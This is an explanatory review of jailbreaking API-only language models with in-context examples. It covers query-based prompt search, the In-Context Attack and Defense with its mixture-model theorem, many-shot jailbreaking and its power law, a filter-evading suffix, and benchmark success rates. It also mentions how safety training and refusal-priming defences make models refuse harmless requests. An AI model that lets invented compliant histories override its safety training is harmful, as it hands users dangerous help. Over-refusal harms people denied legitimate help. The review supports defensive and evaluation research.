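# Generating adversarial prompts against API-only language models with in-context learning

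## What an attacker can and cannot do through an API

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and developers set them by training the model on very large amounts of text. After this stage, the model will continue almost anything, even a request for help with a crime, so developers train it again on examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of prompt security, that too much of this second training makes a model refuse harmless requests as well.

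Safety training makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another. A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. An adversarial trigger is a string added to many different requests to cause an unwanted behaviour. It often looks like gibberish because a search procedure picked the tokens. For example, if a developer has trained a model never to name the colour green, a jailbreak prompt is one question that gets the model to say the word, while a trigger is a string that has the same effect when added to any question about grass, limes or traffic lights.

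The target model is the model under test, and a goal is a request that it is supposed to refuse. The judge is the rule, classifier, model or person used to decide whether a reply counts as a success. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals or attempts judged successful. For example, if naming green counts as a success and the target does so on 12 of 60 colour questions, the ASR is 20%. Transfer is the success of a prompt or method on a model other than the one it was developed on. Hong and colleagues warn that an ASR depends on the target, the judge and the test settings as well as the attack.

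### What the interface gives and what it withholds

The developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which takes requests from a customer's software and returns the model's replies. An attacker's options depend on what the API exposes.

White-box access means full access to a model's weights and gradients. An attacker can use gradients to guide a search, because they show how to change each part of an input to raise or lower a score, such as the probability of a refusal. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between the two. It covers token probabilities (usually given as logarithms, hence "log-probabilities"),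 a view of some internal activity, and fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own data. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Many papers call an attack black-box if it does not use weights or gradients, even when it relies heavily on token probabilities.

Replies are the only output that every API returns. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's interfaces, a caller can ask for up to 128 replies to a single request and, on models that support it, for the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. OpenAI's best models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not support log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop the log-probability settings unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", and these two models do not have that option. Some other models in the family,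 such as GPT-6 Luna, do have it.

The caller also controls the conversation history, which matters more for what follows. By default, a chat model reached through an API keeps no memory between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the caller sends the whole conversation each time, and that the earlier assistant messages in it "don't have to come from Claude". OpenAI's request format also accepts earlier assistant messages. A caller can therefore include replies the model never gave. Ordinary developers do this to show a model the format they want.

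Anthropic's API also lets callers write the opening words of the reply, a "prefill", which the model then continues, but only for Claude 4.5 and earlier. It returns an error for every later model. Anthropic's guide to the alternatives lists reducing refusals among the reasons a developer might have wanted a prefill, which suggests that attackers could use prefills for the same purpose.

Access to fine-tuning is also shrinking. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and Hong and colleagues list malicious fine-tuning among the attacks that overwrite safety training. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it, and from January 6, 2027, it will accept no new fine-tuning jobs from anyone. Callers of the strongest models are therefore increasingly limited to sending and receiving text. They can still fill a long prompt with anything, including an invented history,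 and a method that works by example needs little else.

### Who sends these prompts

Developers attack their own models to find failures before customers do, and they invite outsiders to do the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to a black-box API, granted at the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

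An evaluator may have more access than a customer in other respects. Charnock and colleagues count as black-box some privileges that ordinary accounts lack, such as using versions of the model without harmlessness training or switching off the safety classifiers (separate models that screen prompts and replies). Two testers with "black-box access" may therefore be testing quite different systems.

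A jailbreak prompt that works proves the model has a weakness, but because of these limits, a week of testing without finding one proves little. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling replies cannot cover all possible inputs, and that the result depends on which techniques the evaluator tried. An attacker who wants the forbidden answer has the same access to replies and the same control over the conversation history as the evaluator, but no deadline.

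Academic researchers publish most of the methods, knowing that attackers can read them too. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, say that any such method can help both attackers and defenders. They defend publication by arguing that people could already write jailbreak prompts by hand with little effort, so automation helped defenders more than attackers. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it weakens as models become harder to jailbreak by hand, because automation then gives casual attackers an ability they don't already have.

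### Three routes to a working prompt

People wrote many of the early jailbreak prompts by hand, and some turned the successful ones into prompt templates with slots to fill for each request. An attacker with only API access can automate the search for such prompts in three ways.

One option for an attacker with only API access is to reuse a prompt found on another model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, use its gradients to find a trigger, and send the same string to a closed target. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore counts such prompts among the attacks open to an API user, even though finding them requires white-box access to a model, which an API does not provide. The search requires no queries to the target. Whether the prompt works depends on how closely the open model resembles the closed one.

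Another approach is to search on the target itself. The attacker sends a prompt, scores the reply, changes the prompt, and keeps the change if the score improves. This repeats until the query budget (the number of calls to the target allowed per goal) runs out.

Maus and colleagues searched for the prompt p that minimises the average score (1/n) Σ ℓ(Rᵢ) over n replies R₁, …, Rₙ, where ℓ is low when a reply shows the wanted behaviour. Because text is discrete, their procedure searched a continuous space of vectors that represent tokens, and rounded each candidate to the nearest real tokens before sending it. The goals were innocuous and involved no refusals. They treated Vicuna 13B, an open model, as if it were closed, and within 5,000 prompts they found that a few added tokens could turn its sensible answers into nonsense or into the wrong language. On the image generator Stable Diffusion,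 they tried to override a plain request, such as one for a picture of a mountain, with a different subject. With up to 10,000 prompts per attempt, the better of their two optimisers succeeded for 25% of narrow target classes and 37% of broad ones.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, attacked a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, and set a harder test in which the model had to produce one exact harmful string. They scored each prompt by the log-probability of that string. In each round, the procedure swapped single tokens in the best prompts, screened thousands of variants on a small local model, and sent only the most promising few dozen to the paid API. It succeeded on 79.6% of 574 strings at a cost of at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% at 20 cents. A good part of this success came from the starting prompt, which worked for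 28% of the strings before any search. From random starting prompts, the procedure succeeded on 2 of the first 20 strings.

In a side experiment on the small open model Vicuna 7B, Hayase and colleagues compared a prompt search guided by a larger Vicuna model with reusing prompts made on that larger model. The search elicited 38.8% of the target strings, while the reused prompts elicited none. Requiring exact strings is unusually strict, though, and transferred prompts do better when any compliant reply counts.

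The search did not need a chat model's probabilities in particular; any number that improved a little at a time would do. Hayase and colleagues turned it on the content filter that OpenAI then offered, which returned a score for each category of harm. Using 20 harmful strings, they found a single suffix that got 99.2% of 554 others past the filter, after 2,000 requests. This is a trigger found with no gradients at all. (The filter was not airtight to begin with: about a third of the full set passed with no suffix.)

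The attack's weakness was its dependence on log-probabilities. Around September 2023, before the paper appeared, OpenAI stopped returning them for text supplied in the prompt, and Hayase and colleagues had to reconstruct them from other features of the API at a higher price. OpenAI closed that workaround too in March 2024. A slower one remained in May, but it would have made the attack significantly more expensive. Hayase and colleagues left attacks that work without log-probabilities to future research. Their method doesn't work on a model like GPT-6 Astra, which returns none. An attacker can still run a cruder search that scores the text of the replies, but a refusal and a near-refusal look much alike, so the scores give the search less guidance.

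The remaining option is to have a language model write the prompts. The attacker model receives a goal and writes a candidate prompt in ordinary language. In many designs it also receives the target's reply and tries again. It doesn't need probabilities from the target, because the wording of a refusal gives a clue to what to change. Hayase and colleagues regarded such methods as weaker than their own because these methods cannot make a target emit an exact string. For most goals, however, any wording of the forbidden answer will do, so this objection mostly doesn't apply.

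### Examples in the prompt, on either side

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given the prompt "Paris: P5, Rome: R4, Madrid:", a capable model will continue with "M6", the first letter of the name followed by its length, though the prompt never states the rule. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or shot. The effect disappears if the next call omits the demonstrations. Maus and colleagues credit Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with discovering that a large enough model can take on new tasks this way. They also cite findings that models are sensitive to which examples a prompt contains and to small variations in its template. Any one success rate may therefore partly reflect those choices.

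An attacker can use this ability in two places, which are easy to confuse because researchers call both "in-context learning."

In a target-side method, the caller puts demonstrations in the target's own prompt to change how the target behaves. For the model trained never to name green, these would be invented exchanges in which an assistant names the colour. The caller then asks the real question, and the target may continue the pattern despite its training.

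In an attacker-side method, the demonstrations go to a second model, the attacker model. They are questions that have previously made a target say "green". The attacker model learns from them to write a similar new question, and the target receives only that question. Hong and colleagues' classification also makes this distinction, listing in-context learning among the weaknesses of a target that an attack can exploit and putting attacks written by language models under a separate heading.

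An attacker can put the in-context examples in the target's prompt or in the prompt of a separate attacker model. A target-side method relies on the target's ability to learn from its prompt, which the developer cannot simply train away because it also makes the model useful to customers. However, the attacker pays for every demonstration in every call to the target, the prompt must be long enough to hold them all, and the developer can filter for them. In an attacker-side method, the learning happens on a model the attacker chooses, possibly running on the attacker's own machine, so the target's developer sees only the finished prompt and none of the examples. But the attacker model may refuse to write adversarial prompts if it has had safety training.

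## A few examples in the target's prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, named the target-side method In-Context Attack and paired it with an In-Context Defense. Both put a few harmful questions, each with an answer, ahead of the real request. The assistant complies in the attack's examples and refuses in the defence's. To protect the model trained never to name green, for example, its developer would open every conversation with exchanges in which the assistant declines to name the colour.

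The examples need not resemble the request that follows. Wei and colleagues drew them from unrelated tasks because they wanted the model to pick up a general willingness to comply (or to refuse) rather than a particular skill. An attacker can therefore reuse one set of examples for every goal, calling the target only once each time and doing no search. The prompt also reads as ordinary language, so a filter that looks for improbable strings of tokens is unlikely to catch it.

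The attacker needs some harmful answers to start with. Wei and colleagues took 20 requests at random from AdvBench, a benchmark of about 500 harmful requests, and obtained answers by running GCG, a gradient-based search for triggers, on the open model Vicuna 7B. The attack needs only black-box access to its target, but the examples in these experiments came from white-box access to another model. They obtained examples for the defence more easily, by giving Vicuna harmful requests with no attack and keeping the refusals.

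### A model of why a few examples might be enough

Wei and colleagues explain both methods with a hypothetical model in which the target's replies come from a mixture of two sources:

P = λP_H + (1−λ)P_S

Here P is the probability distribution over the target's replies, P_H is the distribution of a wholly harmful model, P_S is that of a wholly safe one, and λ is the weight on the harmful part, between 0 and 1. Safety training makes λ small but not zero, partly because the training text contains harmful material.

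A conversation in which an assistant has already complied with harmful requests is much more likely under P_H than under P_S. By Bayes' rule, the mixture should therefore put more weight on P_H when it continues such a conversation. To turn this into a number of examples, Wei and colleagues make three assumptions:

- **Requests carry no evidence.** Both components give any request the same probability, so only the answers shift the weight.
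- **Each component ignores earlier context.** In symbols, P_H(a | d, q) = P_H(a | q) for an answer a, a request q and any preceding examples d, and the same holds for P_S.
- **The components are easy to tell apart.** There is a number Δ > 0 such that, for every harmful request, the most likely answer under P_H satisfies ln(P_H(a | q) / P_S(a | q)) > Δ. The most likely answer under P_S satisfies the mirror image.

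Under these assumptions, each harmful example multiplies the odds in favour of P_H by more than e^Δ. After k examples, the odds exceed e^(kΔ) × λ/(1−λ).

The theorem concerns risk, which is the average harmfulness of the reply on a scale from 0 to 1. To bring the target's risk on a new harmful request within ε of the risk under P_H, it is enough to have

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε)

harmful examples. For safe examples, the target is to come within ε of the risk under P_S, and 1−λ takes the place of λ.

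The target's risk is below the risk under P_H by at most the weight still on P_S, which is less than (1/λ)e^(−kΔ). Requiring this expression to be at most ε and solving for k gives the bound without the ln 2, which only makes the bound looser.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ = 0.001, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.1. For harmful examples, the formula gives (0.69 + 6.91 + 2.30)/2 = 4.95, so 5 are enough. For safe examples, it gives (0.69 + 0.001 + 2.30)/2 = 1.50, so 2 are enough. The weight on P_H starts at 0.1%, and successive harmful examples raise it to at least 0.7%, 5%, 29%, 75% and 96%. The first two seem to have very little effect, and the weight then rises sharply.

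The number of examples an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as λ shrinks, which is bad news for developers. If better safety training cut λ from one in a thousand to one in a million, the attacker would need 9 examples instead of 5.

The result for safe examples is weaker than it looks. A developer adds them to protect against requests that come with a jailbreak prompt, and the theorem does not cover that case. On a plain request with λ = 0.001, the target's risk is already within 0.001 of the risk under P_S, so it meets the threshold of 0.1 with no examples. Wei and colleagues say the small number of safe examples in the formula fits their experiments, where one or two were often enough, but that agreement is weak evidence for the theorem if the formula applies to a different situation.

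### Where the assumptions break down

The argument depends most on the assumption about context, which leaves the examples only one possible effect, moving weight between two fixed components. This assumption is also the least believable, since a component that ignored earlier text could not learn in context, or even answer a question that referred back to a previous one.

This implies three things that can be checked. The order of the examples should make no difference, examples of refusals should never make a model less safe, and examples on harmless subjects should have no effect, because both components would presumably answer them alike.

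Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, ran experiments relevant to two of these. They added either three refusals or three harmless exchanges to a system prompt (the developer's standing instruction to the model). One version of the system prompt gave the model the role of a safe assistant, and another gave it the task of answering safely. They then combined AdvBench requests with six well-known handwritten jailbreaks and sent them to five small models.

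Adding refusals lowered the share of safe replies in six of the ten combinations of model and system prompt, which is inconsistent with the mixture model. The largest drop, 15.9 percentage points, was for Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before replying. Adding harmless exchanges cut the older Qwen-7B's share of safe replies from 96.5% to 75.3% with the task prompt, which is also inconsistent with the mixture model.

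Wang and colleagues propose that examples reinforce a role prompt but distract from a task prompt. Their AdvBench results for models without a thinking mode mostly fit this rule. Across all four of their datasets, however, adding refusals also lowered safety slightly on average with the role prompt (by 0.9 points, against 4.0 with the task prompt), and the spread was larger than either average. The effect of a few refusals therefore seems hard to predict. All of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to large ones, but they show that the theorem isn't a general law.

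The assumption about requests is milder, since the attacker writes them anyway. But it rules out the plausible case of a model that becomes more likely to refuse after several harmful questions in a row. The theorem also requires a single Δ that holds for every harmful request, so a tenth example must contribute at least Δ, however similar it is to the previous nine.

Nobody can read λ or Δ from an API that returns only text, so the formula can't be used to predict how many examples a given model will withstand. It is better used to explain why that number might be small.

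### Results on the models of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on three open models of about 7 billion parameters (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen) and on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They used the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, which comes with a trained judge. On AdvBench, they used both that judge and a search for refusal phrases, and a person settled disagreements between the two. The table gives attack success rates for three of the models, averaged over three runs.

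| Examples | GPT-4, AdvBench | GPT-4, HarmBench | Vicuna 7B, AdvBench | Llama 2 7B, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 11% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% | 45% | 12% |
| 10 | 46% | 32% | 87% | 58% |
| 15 | 79% | 55% | 89% | – |
| 20 | 81% | 65% | – | – |

The gaps exist because the open models had context windows of only 4,096 tokens. The strongest model tested therefore also had room for the most examples. With five examples, GPT-4 looked almost immune, so a tester who stopped there would have underestimated its vulnerability.

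GPT-4's curve is flat at first and then steep, as the mixture model predicts. Vicuna's fits less well. The first example in its prompt multiplied the odds of success by more than eight. The next four multiplied them by about 1.75 each on average, the five after that by about 1.5 each, and the last five added almost nothing. If the model's components were fixed and the examples equally informative, each example would multiply the odds by a similar factor. But averaging over easy and hard goals also flattens a curve, so this is only mild evidence against the model.

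On AdvBench, the examples came from the same benchmark as the goals, which may have helped the attack. HarmBench is the fairer test, and the In-Context Attack raised the success rate against GPT-4 there from 11% to 65%. The best of the three rival methods with published HarmBench results for GPT-4 reached 43%. On five open models, the In-Context Attack averaged 59.8%, against 58.8% for GCG, which needs gradients. Wei and colleagues copied the rival figures from the benchmark's website rather than rerunning those methods, so small differences such as the one-point gap with GCG mean little.

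### What a few refusals can prevent

The defence worked best against triggers found on other models. With no defence, such triggers succeeded on 60% of AdvBench goals for Vicuna and 21% for Llama 2. Two refusals at the start of the conversation cut these rates to 4% and 0%. The rate for Qwen fell less, from 35% to 21%.

Results were more mixed against PAIR, a method in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each reply from the target. Two example refusals in the target's prompt reduced PAIR's success rate from 20% to 2% on GPT-4 and from 26% to 2% on Llama 2, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna.

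Wei and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who had prepared for it, by running the GCG search with the refusals already in place. The average ASR on the three open models was 65% without the defence and 40% with it. The attack still succeeded on 75% of goals against Vicuna. This is the more informative test for a published defence, since a serious attacker will take the defence into account.

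When they set the two methods against each other on Vicuna, the developer's refusals came first and the attacker's examples followed:

| Refusals | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

Two refusals nearly cancel one harmful example, but against ten, the attack still succeeds more than half the time. The mixture model predicts roughly this, because each refusal offsets about one harmful example and the attacker can add more. It does not explain why adding a second refusal helps so little. Wei and colleagues suggest that a developer could also place the refusals after the attacker's text. That would help only if later examples influence the model more than earlier ones, which their assumptions rule out.

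In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) independently tested the defence on Vicuna 7B, as one of 29 defences against 19 attacks, and singled it out as one of the better ones. From their figures, the average ASR across the attacks fell from 51% with no defence to about 15%. Against PAIR it fell from 74% to 34%, a much larger improvement than Wei and colleagues had found. The ASR of one attack that only rewords the request barely changed, from 54% to 53%.

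Adding two refusals to the prompt lengthened Vicuna's running time by about 2%. Wei and colleagues call the defence harmless because they found little change in general ability. On MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions, Vicuna's score went from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4's from 8.89 to 9.24. But tests of general ability contain few safe questions that sound dangerous, which a model primed with refusals might wrongly turn down. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured refusals of safe requests under eleven defences, including this one. It found more of them on XSTest, a benchmark that includes safe questions that sound dangerous, than on ordinary conversations, and the rate depended on the model as well as the defence.

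### How newer models fare

Chen and colleagues also ran the In-Context Attack on 14 models, using 342 harmful requests. Among closed models, the ASR ranged from 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 25% for GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5 at 16%. Among open models, it was 2% for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and 43% for DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length.

These rates are far below the 81% of 2023, but better safety training cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also tested Vicuna 7B, an old model, and measured 11% where Wei and colleagues had reported up to 89%. The number of examples may explain this gap, since Wei and colleagues got only 8% from Vicuna with one example. The two groups may also have implemented the attack differently, since Chen and colleagues describe it as a form of "goal hijacking" and its inventors do not. The choice of judge does not explain the gap, because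 Chen and colleagues scored the same Vicuna replies with 19 different judges and all of them gave between 6% and 15%. Their figures are better for comparing models with one another than for measuring progress since 2023.

The largest comparison is *100 AI Models against IICL attack*, a 2026 study by Adversa AI, a security vendor with an interest in the subject. It tested involuntary in-context learning (IICL), a newer method that also relies on a few examples in the target's prompt but presents them differently from a plain conversation. The study covers 100 entries from 17 families of models, counting the same model with and without reasoning as separate entries. Most entries received 250 attempts: five harmful requests, ten variants of the method and five repeats of each combination.

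Success rates varied widely by developer. Across all variants, the method succeeded in 98.0% of attempts on Mistral's models and 1.4% on Anthropic's. Among Anthropic's base models, it succeeded only on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It never succeeded on 36 entries, although 22 of these were reasoning versions of models on which it otherwise succeeded.

Newer releases were not reliably safer. Among OpenAI's models, the best variant's success rate was 0% on GPT-5, 32% on GPT-5.1, 0% on GPT-5.2, 8% on GPT-5.3 and 92% on GPT-5.4. Across all variants, 66.4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.4, and none succeeded against GPT-5.4 Pro, the reasoning version.

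The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning protects a model by giving it a chance to notice what the examples are doing. Over the whole study, attacks succeeded on 9.2% of attempts against entries with reasoning and 39.4% against those without. Yet Tencent's reasoning entry had a higher rate than its counterpart without reasoning, at 73.1% against 21.6%. Some of the pairs, including Tencent's, are different models rather than one model with a setting changed, so they do not isolate the effect of reasoning. Wang and colleagues come closer to isolating it by comparing Qwen3-8B with and without its thinking mode. Under handwritten jailbreaks and no defence, thinking lowered the share of safe replies from 75.6% to 52.0%. Reasoning probably helps when a developer has trained the model to use it for judging requests, and may do little or even harm otherwise.

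Adversa AI also tested the original In-Context Attack, which succeeded in 1.1% of attempts, compared with 24.3% for the newer method. Both methods use the same ability of the target model, so a low success rate for one does not show that the model resists examples in general. Developers may just have trained their models to refuse the well-known version.

The study has several weaknesses:

- It used only five harmful requests. Adversa AI reports that its own earlier study of OpenAI models, *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), reached success rates of up to 100% in a controlled test but 24% on HarmBench, so the choice of requests can make an enormous difference.
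- A rate of 0% is less certain than it appears. The study puts the upper limit at about 1.5%, but 250 attempts that reuse five requests are not 250 independent trials.
- It reached GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro directly through OpenAI, and nearly all other models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Any filtering along the way would count as resistance by the model.
- It contradicts itself in places. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rate of 88% in one passage and 4% in another. It also says that the comparison with older attacks covered all 100 entries, which would take 12,500 attempts, but lists only 5,216.

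These problems could not explain the large gap between Mistral's models and Anthropic's unless filtering differed enormously between providers. The 1.1% figure for the original attack is less reliable. If the comparison covered only some of the entries, as the number of attempts suggests, the figure is not an average over all of them. The study also predates GPT-6, so it does not establish how the strongest current models would do.

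Broader tests also show that resistance has improved unevenly. Hong and colleagues found lower ASRs for newer models overall, but 63% for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. To check whether newer models do well only because their developers trained them on the published benchmarks, they trained two older models directly on HarmBench. This lowered the older models' ASR to 32.1%, still well above the 19.8% of the best newer models, so most of the improvement seems to be real. In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 49 models and found that resistance did not rise steadily with release date. Some Qwen3 models did worse than their Qwen2.5 predecessors.

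*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for eight open-weight models under eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Much of the increase came from the three smaller models, which had an average rise of about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than for plain requests. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including errors by the judge, models failing to understand the altered request, and some models now recognising the look of a jailbreak and refusing for that reason alone. If the last explanation is right, a familiar set of harmful examples could make such a model more cautious, the opposite of what the mixture model predicts.

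## Hundreds of examples in a long prompt

The open models that Wei and colleagues attacked in 2023 had room in their context windows for only 10 or 15 examples. That year, the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used some of the extra room to test prompts with hundreds of examples.

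Many-shot jailbreaking is the In-Context Attack with far more examples. The attacker might use 256 invented exchanges against the model trained never to name green, instead of the 10 or 20 used in the earlier attack. Consumer apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented history, so the plain version of the attack needed an API.

The attacker also needs compliant answers for the examples. Anil and colleagues generated theirs with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. The public had no access to it, but similar open models existed.

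### How success rises with the number of examples

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's main model in late 2023. The table gives the share of its replies that a classifier judged harmful, for four kinds of request. The classifier was also Claude 2.0, with a dozen labelled examples in its prompt, and it agreed with human labels about 98% of the time.

| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
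|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Anil and colleagues slightly oversimplify the results when they say that the attack does not work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. With only about 8 examples, the attack had a 50% success rate at getting Claude 2.0 to insult a user who had asked something innocent, and with 256 examples the rate was above 90%. For the serious requests in the table, the rates at 205 examples were much lower, but they were still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

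The comparison between developers used an easier test. Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B answered yes-or-no questions about their own personality, such as whether they would agree with a ruthless statement. With about 128 examples, all five gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time, so the weakness was not specific to one company's training. But random guessing would give the psychopathic answer about half the time, and the answers contained no dangerous information.

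HarmBench allows a better comparison with other attacks. A separate part of the team, using its own code, tested prompts with 128 examples on 200 HarmBench requests and succeeded on 31% of them against Claude 2.0. PAIR, the best black-box method in the benchmark's original tests of that model, had reached 2%. The two figures come from different judges, but the many-shot attack's judge was usually stricter when they disagreed, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the gap.

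An attacker who wants dangerous information usually has no examples of it to put in the prompt, so Anil and colleagues tested examples on different topics from the request. When the request concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture of every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. For most other categories, leaving out the topic of the request lowered the success rate, although the rate still rose with the number of examples. A varied set of examples therefore seems more likely than a narrow one to make the target comply with requests on other topics.

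### The power law

Success rates are a blunt measure when almost every attempt fails. A defence could make an attack ten times less likely to succeed without changing a measured rate of 0%. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the target assigned to particular harmful replies, and found that it followed a simple law:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

- **P** is the probability of a particular harmful reply after n examples, and E is the average over many requests and sets of examples. The left side is the average negative log-probability, or loss. A lower loss means a more successful attack.
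- **C** sets the height of the curve. With one example, the loss is C + K.
- **α** sets how quickly the loss falls as the attacker adds examples.
- **K** is a floor that the loss approaches but never goes below.

If K is zero, taking logarithms gives log(loss) = log C − α log n, which is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. Anil and colleagues call the line's height the intercept and treat it as a measure of how likely the attack is to work with no examples. This reading is loose because the formula has no finite value at n = 0.

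As an invented example, suppose C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The loss is 10/√4 = 5 with 4 examples and 10/√256 = 0.625 with 256, so the probability rises from e^(−5), or 0.7%, to e^(−0.625), or 54%.

The next table compares three ways in which a defence could change this curve.

| Change | Loss at 4 examples | Loss at 256 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.625 | 256 |
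| C doubles to 20 | 10 | 1.25 | 1,024 |
| α falls to 0.1 | 8.7 | 5.7 | About 1.1 trillion |
| K rises to 2 | 7 | 2.6 | No number is enough |

When α is 0.5, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same loss. The factor is 2^(1/α), so it would be sixteen if α were 0.25. A tester who tried only a few examples would see a large improvement, even though the attack would still work in a longer prompt. Lowering α makes the same loss impractical to reach, and at α = 0 the examples have no effect. Raising the floor on the loss would also work as a defense.

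A defense that only increases the number of examples an attack needs can be good enough if the context window is too short to hold them. Anil and colleagues concede this, but they also found that combining the examples with a known handwritten jailbreak raised the success rate at every length, which offsets some of the increase. Context windows have also grown. The longest prompts in the study used about 340 tokens per example, so 1,024 examples would take about 350,000 tokens, a small part of the longest windows of early 2024.

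The law describes a trend and does not directly give an attack success rate. The probability of a long reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is always tiny. For the serious requests, the measured losses were in the hundreds. The target could comply in its own words long before any particular reply became likely. Measuring the loss requires log-probabilities, so Anil and colleagues left out Google's models.

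Larger models may be more vulnerable. Among Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, the larger ones generally had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given loss. This may not be a general rule. In tests of an older model family on two harmless benchmarks, a law with the same exponent for every size fitted well, and larger models differed only in having a lower floor. That law did not fit the results on the personality questions.

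### Is in-context learning the cause?

Anil and colleagues infer that a target model learns harmful behaviour from examples the same way it learns any other task. They tested the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions, on subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense, and the loss followed power laws there too. If the same mechanism produces both kinds of learning, training a model to resist the attack may also damage its ability to learn useful tasks from examples.

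They also use a toy model to show how such a law could arise. One attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, averages what it reads from each example. The average over n random examples differs from the average over all possible examples, and the variance of this error is proportional to 1/n. The gap between the expected success rate and its limit therefore also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. In real models, the exponent varied with model size, so the actual mechanism must be more complicated.

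The similar curves are only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many formulas fit them. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted four laws to seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were between 0.160 and 0.168 on a normalised scale, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They had derived one of the four laws by assuming that models learn from examples by Bayes' rule. They do not conclude that models really do so, because laws without that assumption fit equally well.

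Learning from examples may not fully explain why these attacks work. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Success rose, fell and rose again as the prompt grew, whereas more harmful examples should always help if learning from them were the whole explanation. Total length mattered more than the number of examples, varying the topics gave no consistent advantage, and for some models the examples did not have to be harmful. They conclude that long prompts in themselves weaken safety training.

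Unlike plain many-shot jailbreaking, Kim and colleagues' main experiments opened with an instruction that pushed the target towards complying. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The experiments may therefore have measured how length weakens resistance to a hostile instruction, rather than how well models learn from examples.

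Length alone also cannot explain why examples about discrimination failed on requests about deception when a mixture of topics succeeded, so the content of the examples clearly mattered for Claude 2.0. In-context learning is probably the main cause of the effect in that model. Length probably contributed too, but Anil and colleagues did not measure its effect separately, since adding examples also made their prompts longer. The results of training suggest that developers can partly suppress the harmful kind of learning while keeping the useful kind.

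### Examples as evidence

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, offer a more detailed account of what the examples do. They start from the same mixture as Wei and colleagues, with an initial weight λ on the harmful mode. If each harmful example adds w, on average, to the log-odds of that mode, the probability of success after k examples is

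p_s + (p_h − p_s) × σ(ln(λ/(1−λ)) + kw)

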